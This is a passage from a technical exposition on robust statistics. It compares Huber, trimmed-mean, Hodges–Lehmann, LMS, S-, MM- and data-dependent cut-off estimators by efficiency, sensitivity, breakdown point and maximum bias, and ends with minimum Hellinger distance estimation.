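| 0 (median) | 100% | 63.7% | 57.1% | 1.25 |
| 0.7 | 48.4% | 84.3% | 18.7% | 1.36 |
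| 1 | 31.7% | 90.3% | 10.7% | 1.46 |
| 1.345 | 17.9% | 95.0% | 5.3% | 1.64 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.10 |
| ∞ (mean) | 0% | 100% | 0% | ∞ |

A cap at k = 3 reduces the sensitivity from infinity to 3.0σ and raises the variance on clean data only 0.04% above that of the mean, because few clean observations are extreme enough for the cap to affect them. Lowering k from 2 to 1.345 reduces the sensitivity by 0.46σ and adds 4.2 percentage points to this excess variance. Going from k = 0.7 to the median reduces the sensitivity by only 0.10σ and adds 38 points, about forty times as much per unit of sensitivity as the step from 2 to 1.345.

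No M-estimator of the centre has a lower sensitivity than the median, but the last step towards it is a poor bargain. At k = 0.1 the premium is 49% instead of 57%, and the sensitivity is less than 0.2% higher than the median's. Anyone who judges robustness by sensitivity alone therefore has little reason to use the median on nearly normal data. (It has other merits, since it needs no estimate of σ and has the smallest possible maximum bias under Huber contamination.)

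Trimmed means lie on the same curve. According to Nagy, the mean that trims a fraction Φ(−k) from each end solves Hampel's problem for normal data among weighted averages of the ordered sample. The 10% trimmed mean corresponds to k = 1.28 and has the same influence function as the Huber estimator with that k, and the same 94% efficiency. A trimmed observation still has influence, because adding one at the top pushes another value across the trimming boundary. The trimmed mean's breakdown point is 10%, compared with 50% for the Huber estimator.

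### Computing the estimate

The tuning constant is in units of σ, so in practice the Huber estimator needs an estimate of spread that bad values cannot easily distort. The usual choice is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the observations from their own median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it estimate σ on normal data. Nagy describes a simple way to compute the estimate:

1. Start from the median, and calculate the spread s.
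2. Give weight 1 to every observation within ks of the current estimate. Give any other observation the weight ks divided by its distance from the estimate.
3. Take the weighted mean as the new estimate, and repeat step 2 until it stops changing.

For the ten sleep differences, the median is 1.30 and the median absolute deviation is 0.40, so s = 0.593. With k = 1.345, values within 0.80 hours of the estimate get full weight. The estimate converges to 1.37 hours, and the largest value, 4.6, gets a weight of about a quarter. The plain average would give the same answer if we moved 4.6 and 2.4 down to 2.17 and moved 0.0 up to 0.57. The Huber estimator treats every extreme value much as Guttman and Smith's third rule treats a single suspect reading, moving it only as far as the limit.

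The clerk's misplaced decimal points leave this estimate at 1.37, because the two largest values lie beyond the limit whether they are recorded as 2.4 and 4.6 or as 24 and 46, and the median absolute deviation is the same in both cases. The 10% trimmed mean, however, rose to 4.10 after the second error.

### Huber's game against the worst contamination

Hampel's solution does not determine k. In his 1964 paper, Huber had already derived the same family of estimators from a different problem, a game that links k to the amount of contamination. The statistician chooses ψ, and an opponent chooses a symmetric distribution H for the bad values. The data follow Huber contamination of a standard normal, and the statistician's loss is n times the large-sample variance of the estimate. Because H is symmetric, the estimate stays centred on the true value and only the variance matters.

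Huber used the large-sample variance because the bad values in a finite sample can form a majority by chance. This possibility makes the worst-case variance infinite for any estimator that always stays within the range of the data.

For an M-estimator, the loss is E[ψ(X)²]/(E[ψ′(X)])², where ψ′ is the slope of ψ. If the statistician uses Huber's ψ, the opponent does the most harm by placing every bad value beyond ±k. There ψ² is at its maximum, k², which raises the numerator, and the slope is zero, which keeps the denominator small. How far beyond ±k the bad values lie doesn't affect the loss.

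This sets a limit on the loss from Huber's ψ. To prove that no other ψ has a lower limit, Huber constructed a contaminated distribution against which his own ψ is the best reply. Its density is

f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k,

f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(k)·exp(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k.

The distribution f₀ is normal in the centre and exponential in the tails. Its score is x in the centre and ±k in the tails, which is Huber's ψ. The Huber estimator is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimator for f₀, and no other estimator has a smaller large-sample variance there. All the bad values in f₀ lie beyond ±k, which is the opponent's best choice against the Huber estimator, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. The distribution f₀ is called least favourable because it has the smallest Fisher information of any distribution the opponent can choose.

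The probabilities in f₀ must add up to one, which gives the equation that links k to ε:

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε).

Solving it for three contamination proportions gives the table below. Both worst-case columns are in units of σ²/n, and the mean's worst case is infinite in every row.

| Contamination proportion ε | k | Premium on clean data | Worst-case variance, Huber estimator | Worst-case variance, median |
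|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.945 | 1.2% | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| 5% | 1.398 | 4.7% | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 10% | 1.140 | 8.1% | 1.49 | 1.94 |

In this range, the percentage of accuracy lost on clean data is close to the percentage of contamination that the estimator is designed to withstand. The worst-case variance rises much faster with contamination, reaching 1.49 at 10%. If we could identify and discard the bad values, the variance would rise only to 1.11, so most of the increase comes from not knowing which values are bad.

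The statistician does not need to know ε precisely. The common choice k = 1.345, which gives 95% efficiency on clean normal data, is optimal when ε is about 5.8%, near the lower end of Hampel's range for ordinary data. If the true proportion is 1%, the worst-case variance with this k is 1.09, compared with 1.07 for the optimal k. At 10%, it is 1.50, compared with 1.49. Under Tukey's 10% contamination, which is milder than the worst case, the same k gives a variance of 1.30, compared with 1.80 for the mean.

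Huber had expected the least favourable distribution to have much heavier tails than it does. At ε = 10%, half of the bad values lie within 2.7σ of the centre and only 4% lie beyond 5σ. Values this close to the centre are hard to tell apart from good ones. Very distant values would do no more damage to the Huber estimator, and the statistician could do better by ignoring them.

Some M-estimators give distant outliers no influence by using a ψ that returns to zero at large distances. In one version that Hampel proposed, ψ rises in a straight line up to 2.5 median absolute deviations, stays flat up to 4.5 and then falls to zero at 9.5. This estimator is still about 95% efficient on normal data, and it gives an estimate of 1.29 for the sleep data. Such estimators give up the best guarantee against the worst symmetric contamination to get better results when outliers are far away.

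### How the two optimality results are related

Hampel and Huber arrived at the same estimators because their problems are mathematically equivalent. For any non-decreasing ψ, *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* shows that the worst-case variance in Huber's game is

V/(1 − ε) + ε·γ²/(1 − ε)²,

where V is the variance on clean data, in units of σ²/n, and γ is the sensitivity in units of σ. Hampel minimised V for a fixed limit on γ. Huber in effect minimised a weighted sum of V and γ², with more weight on γ² when the contamination proportion is larger.

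The lecture notes nevertheless find "a deep statistical meaning" in Hampel's problem and call Huber's "just a nice mathematical elaboration". Nagy is more favourable to Huber's approach because it guarantees performance under a stated amount of contamination, whereas the influence function describes only vanishingly small amounts. However, Huber's approach gives explicit solutions only in fairly simple models, and Hampel's method works much more widely. Huber's formulation is more useful for choosing k, since most people find it easier to guess a percentage of bad data than to name an acceptable sensitivity.

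The symmetry assumption is the weakest part of Huber's minimax game, because real errors often fall mainly on one side and cause bias as well as variance. Jaeckel's *Robust Estimates of Location* (1971) extended the minimax result to trimmed means and rank-based estimators and allowed some asymmetry. *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, by Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, treated bias and variance together for fully asymmetric contamination.

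### When the assumed model has a bounded score

Efficiency and bounded influence conflict under the normal distribution because its score is unbounded. If the assumed distribution has a bounded score, the efficient estimator already has a bounded influence function, so no efficiency is lost.

The logistic distribution looks much like the normal but has exponential tails. Its score is (eˣ − 1)/(eˣ + 1), which lies between −1 and 1. For a t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the score is (ν + 1)x/(ν + x²), which is largest at x = √ν. The Laplace score is the sign of x.

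The next table compares these models, with sensitivities in units of each distribution's standard deviation. The median always has the lowest possible sensitivity.

| Assumed model | Sensitivity of the efficient estimator | Lowest possible sensitivity | Efficiency of the median | Efficiency of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | ∞ | 1.25 | 64% | 100% |
| Logistic | 1.65 | 1.10 | 75% | 91% |
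| t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1.39 | 1.02 | 77% | 80% |
| Laplace | 0.71 | 0.71 | 100% | 50% |

The conflict disappears completely only for the Laplace distribution, where the median is both the most efficient and the least sensitive estimator. In the logistic and t models, the efficient estimator already has finite sensitivity, but reducing that sensitivity further raises the variance.

Jeffreys fitted t-distributions to careful measurements, and the longest-tailed had 5 degrees of freedom. For data from that distribution, with no gross errors, the Huber estimator with k = 1.345 and a spread based on the median absolute deviation is 99% efficient in large samples, while the mean is 80% efficient. The Huber estimator therefore loses 5% efficiency relative to the mean only when the data are very close to normal. If Jeffreys was right about good measurements, it is often more accurate than the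 mean even without contamination.

An estimator that is efficient for a longer-tailed model loses some accuracy on normal data, but the loss can be small, as with a well-known rank-based estimator that is efficient for the logistic model.

### The Hodges–Lehmann estimator

The Hodges–Lehmann estimator is the median of the averages of all pairs of observations. Averaging the pairs recovers most of the information that the ordinary median loses, and taking the median of those averages limits the effect of outliers. For the sleep data, Hampel gives an estimate of 1.32. Nagy derives the estimator from the Wilcoxon rank test and shows that it is the efficient rank-based estimator for the logistic distribution.

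The Hodges-Lehmann estimator's efficiency on normal data is 3/π, or 95.5%. Mood had calculated this figure for the rank test in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests*, along with 2/π for a test based on medians. Hodges and Lehmann (1963) then proved in *Estimates of Location Based on Rank Tests* that an estimator derived from a rank test has the same efficiency relative to the mean as the test has relative to the t-test.

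For a symmetric distribution with density f, the influence function of the Hodges–Lehmann estimator is (F(x) − ½)/∫f², which rises smoothly with x and levels off. On normal data, its sensitivity, the maximum absolute value of this function, is √π σ, or about 1.77σ. A Huber estimator with the same sensitivity has k = 1.56 and is 96.9% efficient, so the Hodges–Lehmann estimator is slightly less efficient than Hampel's optimum.

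The Hodges–Lehmann estimator needs no tuning constant and no estimate of spread. On a symmetric distribution with density f and variance σ², its variance is 1/(12(∫f²)²n), so its efficiency relative to the mean is 12σ²(∫f²)². This efficiency never falls below 86.4%, whatever the shape of the distribution, and has no upper limit. The estimator's breakdown point is about 29%.

Nagy calls the estimator "surprisingly non-robust" by the standard of the influence function, because its sensitivity grows without limit as ∫f² approaches zero. His example is a uniform distribution that becomes wider and wider. But the standard deviation σ grows at the same rate, so the sensitivity stays at 1.73σ. The 86.4% bound implies that the sensitivity never exceeds 1.86σ for any symmetric distribution with finite variance, so the objection is more about the unit of measurement than about the estimator.

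Another rank-based estimator, which uses normal scores, is fully efficient on normal data and has a breakdown point of 24%, but its influence function is unbounded. The practical drawback of the Hodges–Lehmann estimator is that its balance between robustness and efficiency can't be adjusted. Someone who trusts the data enough to want 99% efficiency, or who wants a sensitivity below 1.77σ on normal data, needs an estimator with an adjustable constant.

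## Bias, breakdown and two-stage estimators

Relative efficiency, the premium and the worst-case variance in Huber's game all measure random error, which shrinks as the sample grows. They leave out the bias from one-sided contamination, which remains however large the sample is.

### When bias outweighs variance

The maximum bias of an estimator is the largest shift that a contamination proportion ε can cause in an unlimited sample. For the median of normal data, an opponent does the most harm by placing every bad value far out on the same side. If the bad values are all high, the median moves up to the point t where the good data below it make up half of the whole mixture, so (1 − ε)Φ(t/σ) = ½. The maximum bias is therefore

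σ·Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

No estimator can guarantee a smaller maximum bias than the median's, as Diakonikolas and Kane's pair of indistinguishable mixtures shows. If the two normal distributions are centred at −b and b, a share 2Φ(b/σ) − 1 of each lies outside the other. Bad values can fill these gaps and make the mixtures identical if (1 − ε) times that share is at most ε. Any estimate then misses one of the centres by at least b, and the largest b that meets this condition is the median's maximum bias.

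The next table compares this bias with the median's standard error on clean data, 1.25σ/√n. Fraiman and colleagues give an equation for the maximum bias of other M-estimators, which the table uses for the Huber estimator with k = 1.345 and known σ. The last column gives the sample size above which the median has the lower mean squared error when all the bad values lie far out on one side.

| ε | Maximum bias, median | n at which it equals the median's standard error | Maximum bias, Huber estimator | n above which the median is more accurate |
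|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013σ | 9,800 | 0.017σ | 4,500 |
| 5% | 0.066σ | 360 | 0.086σ | 160 |
| 10% | 0.140σ | 80 | 0.182σ | 30 |

(Contamination also raises the median's standard error slightly, which moves the three crossing points in the third column to about 10,000, 400 and 100.)

With 360 observations and 5% contamination, the squared bias equals the median's variance on clean data. Only about a third of that variance comes from using the median instead of a more efficient estimator. In larger samples, the Huber estimator's 95% efficiency is a poor guide to its accuracy under one-sided contamination, because its maximum bias is about 30% larger than the median's.

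Huber assumed symmetric contamination in 1964 because bias would otherwise dominate in the large-sample limit and make the relatively inefficient median the best choice. He defended the assumption by arguing that random error usually matters more than bias at practical sample sizes and contamination rates. In the table, this is true of a laboratory experiment with 20 readings, but not of a survey with 5,000 respondents and a few percent of one-sided errors.

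Confidence intervals that ignore the bias contain the true value less often as the sample grows. Fraiman and colleagues simulated normal data in which 10% of the values were errors at 4σ, and computed the usual 95% interval from the Huber estimator with k = 1.345. The interval contained the true centre in 91% of samples of 20, 67% of samples of 100 and 39% of samples of 200. With 5% errors, it contained the centre in 82% of samples of 200.

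They then looked for the shortest interval that keeps its stated coverage under any contamination up to ε. For 95% intervals and ε = 5%, the best tuning constant k falls from 1.16 at 20 observations to 0.55 at 500, which lowers the efficiency on clean normal data from 93% to 81%. At 500 observations, the interval's half-length is 0.157σ, compared with 0.088σ for an interval based on the mean of clean data. The best k therefore depends on the sample size as well as the amount of contamination.

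### Redescending functions

An M-estimator can avoid some of this bias with a redescending ψ, one that returns to zero at large distances as Hampel's does. The best-known example is Tukey's biweight,

ψ(u) = u(1 − u²/c²)² for |u| ≤ c, and ψ(u) = 0 for |u| > c,

where u is the distance from the estimate in units of the estimated σ. With c = 4.685, it is 95% efficient on clean normal data.

Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, worked out when M-estimators converge to the right value even though a fixed share of the data is bad. The median and the Huber estimator do not converge to it if the bad values all lie just above the largest good one. The biweight does if the good observations form a large enough majority and the bad ones move ever further out as the sample grows. This does not contradict the lower bound on the bias, because the argument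 for that bound has an opponent place the bad values among the good ones.

In their simulations, 80% of the observations were standard normal and the rest lay 1σ or 3σ above the largest good value. The table gives the average bias at 400 observations. Estimators that need a value for σ use the median absolute deviation to estimate it. Least trimmed squares averages whichever subset of a chosen size has the smallest spread, and here the method also estimated that size from the data.

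| Estimator | Bias, outliers 1σ beyond the good data | Bias, outliers 3σ beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.780 | 1.180 |
| Median | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| Huber estimator | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| Biweight | 0.505 | 0.087 |
| Least trimmed squares | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The biweight does no better than the Huber estimator against the nearer outliers, because contamination also inflates the median absolute deviation. With 20% of the data bad on one side, the median absolute deviation overstates σ by 38%, so the biweight ignores only values beyond about 6.5σ. The outliers in the two columns lie near 3.9σ and 5.9σ. Even at 6,400 observations, the bias with the nearer outliers was 0.386. Least trimmed squares does very well here, but the simulation fits that estimator's assumptions exactly, since every bad value lies outside the range of the good ones.

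Redescending functions have two further drawbacks. First, observations where ψ is falling reduce its average slope and so increase the variance. Huber therefore complains that the biweight falls too steeply and prefers Hampel's earlier three-part function, though he concedes that users may not notice the difference. Second, the equation Σψ = 0 can have several solutions. A tight cluster of outliers can produce one at its centre, because an estimate there gives the good data no weight. The result depends on where the search begins, so a redescending estimator needs a resistant starting point.

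### Regression and outlying predictors

A linear regression explains each response yᵢ by a vector of predictors xᵢ through yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ + uᵢ, where β holds the coefficients and uᵢ is the error. Least squares minimises the sum of the squared residuals rᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ. Huber-type regression solves

Σψ(rᵢ/s)·xᵢ = 0,

with s an estimate of the spread of the errors. The function ψ limits the effect of a large residual, but xᵢ multiplies it, and nothing limits xᵢ.

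Suppose ten points with x = 1, 2, …, 10 lie exactly on the line y = 2x, and a clerk enters the last x as 100. We fit a line through the origin. With ψ capped at k, the nine good points can pull on the slope with a total force of at most (1 + 2 + … + 9)k = 45k, while the bad point can pull with up to 100k, so the fitted line stays close to the bad point. Least squares gives a slope of 0.25 instead of 2, and least absolute deviations, the regression version of the median, gives 0.20. The median is as resistant as possible for estimating a single centre, but its regression version breaks down here because of one mistyped x.

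Statisticians first tried generalised M-estimators, which give less weight to observations with unusual predictors. These estimators have bounded influence functions, but Peter Rousseeuw's *Least Median of Squares Regression* (1984) notes that their breakdown point is at most 1/(p + 1), where p is the number of coefficients. With ten coefficients, that limit is about 9%.

Rousseeuw's alternative, least median of squares (LMS), chooses the coefficients that minimise the median of the squared residuals. In the example above, nine of the ten residuals are zero at a slope of 2, so LMS finds the right line. Its breakdown point approaches 50% in large samples. When it estimates a single centre, LMS gives the midpoint of the shortest interval that contains half the data. For the ten sleep differences, the shortest interval with six of the values runs from 0.8 to 1.4, so the estimate is 1.10 hours.

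The position of this interval varies greatly from sample to sample. The error of LMS shrinks only as n^(−1/3), instead of the usual n^(−1/2), so its efficiency on normal data tends to zero as n grows. This slow rate had already appeared in the Princeton robustness study of 1970–71, in one of Tukey's estimators, the mean of the shortest half of the sample. According to Huber, Hampel later modified and generalised that estimator into LMS.

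Least trimmed squares (LTS) minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals. For the sleep data with h = 6, it averages the same six values and gives 1.17 hours. LTS has the usual convergence rate. With h near n/2, its breakdown point is 50%, but Klooster and Nielsen put its efficiency on clean normal data at about 7%.

S-estimators use the data more smoothly. For any candidate coefficients, one first defines a scale s for the residuals by

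(1/n)·Σρ(rᵢ/s) = b,

where ρ rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. The S-estimate is the set of coefficients with the smallest s. Its breakdown point is the smaller of b and 1 − b, so b = ½ gives the maximum. With the biweight version of ρ, this choice requires c = 1.547 if s is to estimate σ correctly on normal data. The estimator then ignores every residual beyond 1.547σ, which covers 12% of clean observations, and gives a residual of 1σ only 34% of full weight.

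*On the Maximum Bias Functions of MM-Estimates and Constrained M-Estimates of Regression* (Berrendero, Mendes and Tyler, 2007) gives the efficiency of this S-estimator as 28.7%. Retuning it to 95% efficiency lowers the breakdown point to 12%. An S-estimator cannot have both a high breakdown point and high efficiency, because one constant determines both.

### The MM-estimator

Yohai (1987), in *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression*, separated the two tasks. The MM-estimator, in its usual biweight form, takes three steps:

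1. Compute an S-estimate with a breakdown point of 50%. Its low efficiency does not matter, because it serves only as a start.
2. Compute the robust scale s of its residuals, and keep s fixed from then on.
3. Starting from the S-estimate, minimise Σρ₂(rᵢ/s), where ρ₂ is the biweight function with a larger constant c, such as 4.685. In practice one repeats a weighted least-squares fit, giving each observation the weight (1 − (rᵢ/(cs))²)² and giving zero weight to any residual beyond cs.

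The larger constant makes the estimator much more efficient on clean data. A residual of 1σ now gets 91% of full weight, and one of 2σ gets 67%. In large samples, the efficiency depends only on the function in step 3 and can be as close to 100% as one likes.

Step 3 also cannot move the estimate arbitrarily far from the good data. The average loss at the S-estimate is ½ under the original ρ, so it is at most ½ under ρ₂, which is never larger than ρ. A fit far from the good data would give nearly all good observations the maximum loss of 1, and the average would exceed ½ if they are a clear majority. Step 3 only lowers the loss, so it never reaches such a fit. The MM-estimator therefore keeps the 50% breakdown point of the initial S-estimate.

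### A cut-off that depends on the data

An MM-estimator still loses about 5% efficiency on clean data. *A Class of Robust and Fully Efficient Regression Estimators* (Gervini and Yohai, 2002) eliminated this loss in the large-sample limit. An older two-stage method dropped every observation whose residual from a robust fit exceeded 2.5 robust standard deviations, then applied least squares to the rest. This method always discards about 1.2% of clean normal data, and if the initial fit is LMS, the final estimate converges at the same slow n^(−1/3) rate.

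Gervini and Yohai let the data determine the cut-off:

1. Fit a resistant regression, and divide its residuals by a robust scale.
2. For every t of at least 2.5, compare the share of absolute residuals above t with the share expected for normal errors. Let d be the largest excess.
3. Drop the fraction d of observations with the largest absolute residuals.
4. Apply least squares to the rest.

With 1,000 observations, we expect about 12 residuals beyond 2.5 if the data are clean. If there are 62, and the excess is no larger at any higher t, the method drops about 50 observations. On clean normal data, the excess d tends to zero and the cut-off grows without limit, so the final estimate becomes equivalent to least squares, with 100% efficiency, even when the initial fit is LMS. In large samples, the final estimate's breakdown point is at least as high as that of the initial estimators, so it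 can reach 50%.

Gervini and Yohai's estimator has both full efficiency and a 50% breakdown point. This is consistent with the earlier result that limiting influence always reduces accuracy on normal data, because the estimator has the same unbounded influence function as least squares. An influence function describes the effect of a vanishing amount of contamination, for which the cut-off goes to infinity. With any fixed proportion of distant outliers, however, the cut-off stays finite, so the estimate stays bounded.

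A more recent method reaches full efficiency by changing its tuning constant with the sample size. Hammouda, Ndaoud and Seghouane (2025), in *Robust Regression Under Adversarial Contamination*, studied the Welsch estimator, whose redescending function is ψ(r) = r·exp(−τr²/2). They start the search from the least absolute deviations estimate and prove that this point usually lies in a region where the loss is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false solution. They also prove that sufficiently large errors in the responses add no bias.

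For full efficiency on clean data, however, τ must shrink at nearly the rate 1/n. The influence of a residual peaks at 1/√τ, so with τ = 4/n and 400 observations, an error of 10σ has the greatest effect. The bound for general contamination uses a different τ, which depends on the number of bad observations. The starting point is robust only to bad responses, so Hammouda and colleagues recommend filtering the data first if the predictors may be bad too.

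### What higher efficiency does to the bias

The maximum bias of a regression slope is much larger than that of a centre. Suppose the bad points lie at extreme predictor values along a line whose slope is wrong by t, in units where the errors and the predictors have standard deviation 1. Fitting these points increases the spread of the good residuals by a factor of √(1 + t²), or about 1 + t²/2 when t is small. An estimator that minimises the size of the residuals will fit the bad points if this increase, proportional to t², is less than the reduction from fitting a share ε of the data closely. The bias can therefore grow in proportion to √ε. With 1% contamination, the maximum bias of LMS is 0.22, while a least-squares slope from 1,000 clean observations has a standard error of 0.03.

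The next table gives the maximum bias of five estimators, all with a breakdown point of 50%, for normally distributed predictors. The figures for LMS and for the data-dependent cut-off come from Gervini and Yohai, who considered only bad values concentrated at one point. The other figures follow from the formulas of Berrendero and colleagues.

| Estimator | Large-sample efficiency | Maximum bias, ε = 5% | ε = 10% | ε = 20% |
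|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS | 0% | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.52 |
| Data-dependent cut-off, LMS start | 100% | 0.54 | 0.85 | 1.56 |
| S-estimator | 29% | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.65 |
| MM-estimator | 85% | 0.64 | 1.01 | 1.95 |
| MM-estimator | 95% | 0.78 | 1.25 | 2.42 |

Tuning the MM-estimator from 85% to 95% efficiency lowers its variance on clean data by about 11% but raises its maximum bias by nearly a quarter. With 100 observations, the higher efficiency reduces the variance of one slope by 0.0012 when the data are clean, and adds 0.52 to the squared bias when 10% of the data are contaminated in the most harmful way. By Anscombe's comparison of premium and protection, the change therefore lowers the average squared error only if fewer than about one data set in 400 is contaminated that badly.

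Maronna and Yohai (2013), in *High finite-sample efficiency and robustness based on distance-constrained maximum likelihood*, recommend 85% for a similar reason, but state that the maximum bias at this setting is the same as the S-estimator's. The formulas of Berrendero and colleagues give a larger value. The results probably differ because the formulas assume the last step finds the lowest loss overall, whereas in practice the search starts at the S-estimate and can stop at a nearby minimum. According to both papers, the bias at 95% is higher than it needs to be.

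Higher efficiency does not always bring more bias. Berrendero and colleagues also examined constrained M-estimators, which minimise the average loss and the scale together. One version is 61% efficient, yet its maximum bias never exceeds that of the S-estimator with 29% efficiency. The estimator with the data-dependent cut-off achieves a larger gain, raising the efficiency of LMS from zero to 100% while adding only about 0.02 to the bias at 10% contamination.

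### Efficiency in finite samples

Large-sample efficiencies can be misleading at ordinary sample sizes. In Gervini and Yohai's simulations with five coefficients and an S-estimate as the start, their method, which is fully efficient in large samples, was 50% efficient at 50 observations, 74% at 100 and 96% at 1,000. The cut-off is set from the residuals, and in a small sample even clean data can produce a few large residuals by chance.

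Maronna and Yohai also found that MM-estimators fall short of their nominal efficiency in small samples. They simulated normal errors with five kinds of predictor distribution and reported the lowest of the five efficiencies. With five predictors, an MM-estimator with a nominal efficiency of 85% reached 65% at 25 observations, 77% at 50 and 81% at 100. At 25 observations, its variance was therefore about 53% higher than that of least squares, three times the increase implied by its nominal efficiency.

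Their remedy combines the robust fit with least squares. They choose the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared residuals among all those close enough to the MM-estimate. In its simpler form, the result is

t·(least-squares estimate) + (1 − t)·(MM-estimate), with t = min(1, √(δ/d)),

where d measures the squared distance between the two estimates and δ = 0.3p/n is the permitted distance. If the two fits nearly agree, the method returns least squares. If they differ widely, t is small and the result stays near the robust fit. Tukey advised analysts to compute both kinds of estimate and to think hard when they disagree, and this formula turns the comparison into a rule.

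In the same simulations, the combined estimator was 84% efficient at 25 observations and 98% at 100. The next table covers ten predictors and 200 observations. Its last two columns give the largest mean squared error over a range of outlier positions, with normal predictors. Least squares on clean data has a mean squared error of about 0.06 in this setting.

| Estimator | Lowest efficiency, clean data | Largest error, 10% contamination | Largest error, 20% contamination |
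|---|---|---|---|
| S-estimator | 25% | 0.97 | 3.55 |
| MM-estimator, 85% | 81% | 0.54 | 2.47 |
| Data-dependent cut-off | 89% | 0.48 | 2.32 |
| Combined with least squares | 99% | 0.46 | 2.27 |
| Bondell–Stefanski | 99.9% | 1.53 | 8.70 |

The first four rows show no trade-off, since worst-case error falls as efficiency rises. The S-estimator's random error is so large that it adds noticeably to the total even under contamination. A trade-off does appear in the last row, for a 2013 estimator by Bondell and Stefanski that is almost fully efficient on clean data. It is less than one percentage point more efficient than the combined estimator but has more than three times the worst-case error. All the bad points in this simulation shared a single predictor value, so another arrangement might produce larger errors.

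### The dispute over high breakdown points

Huber regards "uncritical insistence on a high (close to 50%) breakdown point" as no less foolish than using a method with a breakdown point below 5%. He blames this insistence partly on Tukey's emphasis on very heavy tails and partly on a 1983 paper he wrote with David Donoho.

His main technical objection concerns designed experiments. The most efficient design for a straight line places half the observations at each end of the range. An opponent who corrupts half the observations at one end, a quarter of the total, can ruin any estimate. With p predictors, the corresponding design has p + 1 corners, and the highest possible breakdown point for any estimator, including LMS and S-estimators, is about 1/(2(p + 1)), or 5% for nine predictors.

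Moving every design point slightly, so that no two coincide, raises the breakdown point of LMS to nearly 50%, although the experiment has hardly changed. LMS achieves this by relying more on a value extrapolated from the distant corners than on the observations at the corner itself. The extrapolation depends on tiny differences between neighbouring points, so rounding errors in the data can distort it. Huber concludes that high-breakdown regression is not necessarily robust.

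The designers of high-breakdown methods accept part of this criticism. Maronna and Yohai point out that a 50% breakdown point guarantees only that the error is finite, and it may still be very large. One of their simulations has ten predictors, an intercept and 50 observations. The highest possible breakdown point for a regression of this size is 40%, by a formula that Salibian-Barrera and Yohai (2006) quote. Yet with 20% contamination, even the best estimator had a worst-case mean squared error of 10, compared with about 0.3 for least squares on clean data.

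A low breakdown point is also risky. With ten coefficients, the generalised M-estimators fail at 9% contamination or less, and Huber considers 1–10% gross errors usual. A resistant starting estimate is therefore useful even when nobody expects 40% of the data to be bad. If a large sample does contain that much contamination, Huber recommends studying the bad part with a mixture model, because there may be enough data to identify its source.

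## Estimation by minimising a divergence

The robust regression methods above give less weight to an observation when its residual is large. A related family gives less weight to an observation when it is improbable under the assumed model, so these methods also work for counts, lifetimes and other data that are far from normal. They choose the parameter value whose density is closest to the data. There are many ways to define "closest", and some give much more robust estimates than others.

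A divergence d(g, f) measures how far a density f is from a density g. It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise, but it need not be symmetric. Let g be the distribution of the data and f_θ the model. The best-known divergence is that of Kullback and Leibler:

∫g log(g/f_θ) = ∫g log g − ∫g log f_θ.

Only the last term depends on θ. If we replace the average over g with the average over the sample, we minimise −(1/n)·Σ log f_θ(xᵢ), which gives the maximum likelihood estimate. For a normal model with σ = 1, each observation adds (xᵢ − θ)²/2 to the sum, apart from a constant. An observation 10σ from the centre adds 50, as much as a hundred observations at 1σ. Because this amount has no upper limit, a single outlier can dominate the fit.

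### Minimum Hellinger distance

The squared Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the two densities:

∫(√g − √f_θ)² = 2 − 2∫√(g·f_θ).

The squared Hellinger distance between the data density g and the model density f_θ never exceeds 2, and minimising it means maximising the overlap ∫√(g·f_θ). If a share ε of the data is bad and lies far from the rest, a model fitted to the good data has an overlap of about √(1 − ε), and one fitted to the bad data has an overlap of at most about √ε. Minimising the distance therefore selects the good fit as long as less than half of the data is bad.

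Suppose 90% of the counts in a very large sample come from a Poisson distribution with mean 2, and the other 10% all equal the same wrong value. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the Poisson mean is the sample mean.

| Value of the bad counts | Sample mean | Minimum Hellinger estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.20 | 2.17 |
| 6 | 2.40 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 2.80 | 2.03 |
| 20 | 3.80 | 2.00 |

Counts of 4 are common under the model, with a probability of 9%, so they move the Hellinger estimate almost as far as they move the mean. Counts of 20 are practically impossible under the model and have no visible effect on the Hellinger estimate.

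Rudolf Beran, who proposed the minimum Hellinger estimator in 1977, showed that it is also fully efficient in large samples when the model is correct. Like Gervini and Yohai's regression estimator, it has the same influence function as the efficient method, which here is maximum likelihood. That function is unbounded for a normal or Poisson mean, so the earlier result on limited influence does not apply.

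### The residual adjustment function

Lindsay (1994), in *Efficiency Versus Robustness*, explained why the influence function is a poor guide to the robustness of this estimator. For count data, let r(x) be the fraction of the sample equal to x, and define the residual

δ(x) = r(x)/f_θ(x) − 1.

The residual is zero where the data and the model agree, −1 where the model predicts a value that the sample lacks, and very large where a nearly impossible value occurs. Maximum likelihood, minimum Hellinger distance and many related methods solve an equation of the form

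Σ A(δ(x))·f_θ(x)·s(x) = 0,

where s is the score and the sum runs over all possible values x. The function A is the residual adjustment function. Maximum likelihood has A(δ) = δ, and minimum Hellinger distance has A(δ) = 2(√(1 + δ) − 1). For a residual of 0.1 the Hellinger function gives 0.098, almost the same as likelihood, but for a residual of one million it gives only about 2,000.

In a large clean sample, every residual that matters is close to zero, where the two functions are nearly equal, so the two estimators have the same large-sample variance. The influence function also describes only small residuals, because the residual at x is roughly t/f_θ(x) and the influence function takes the limit as the contaminated fraction t goes to zero. If t is fixed instead, the residual is very large wherever the model probability f_θ(x) is much smaller than t.

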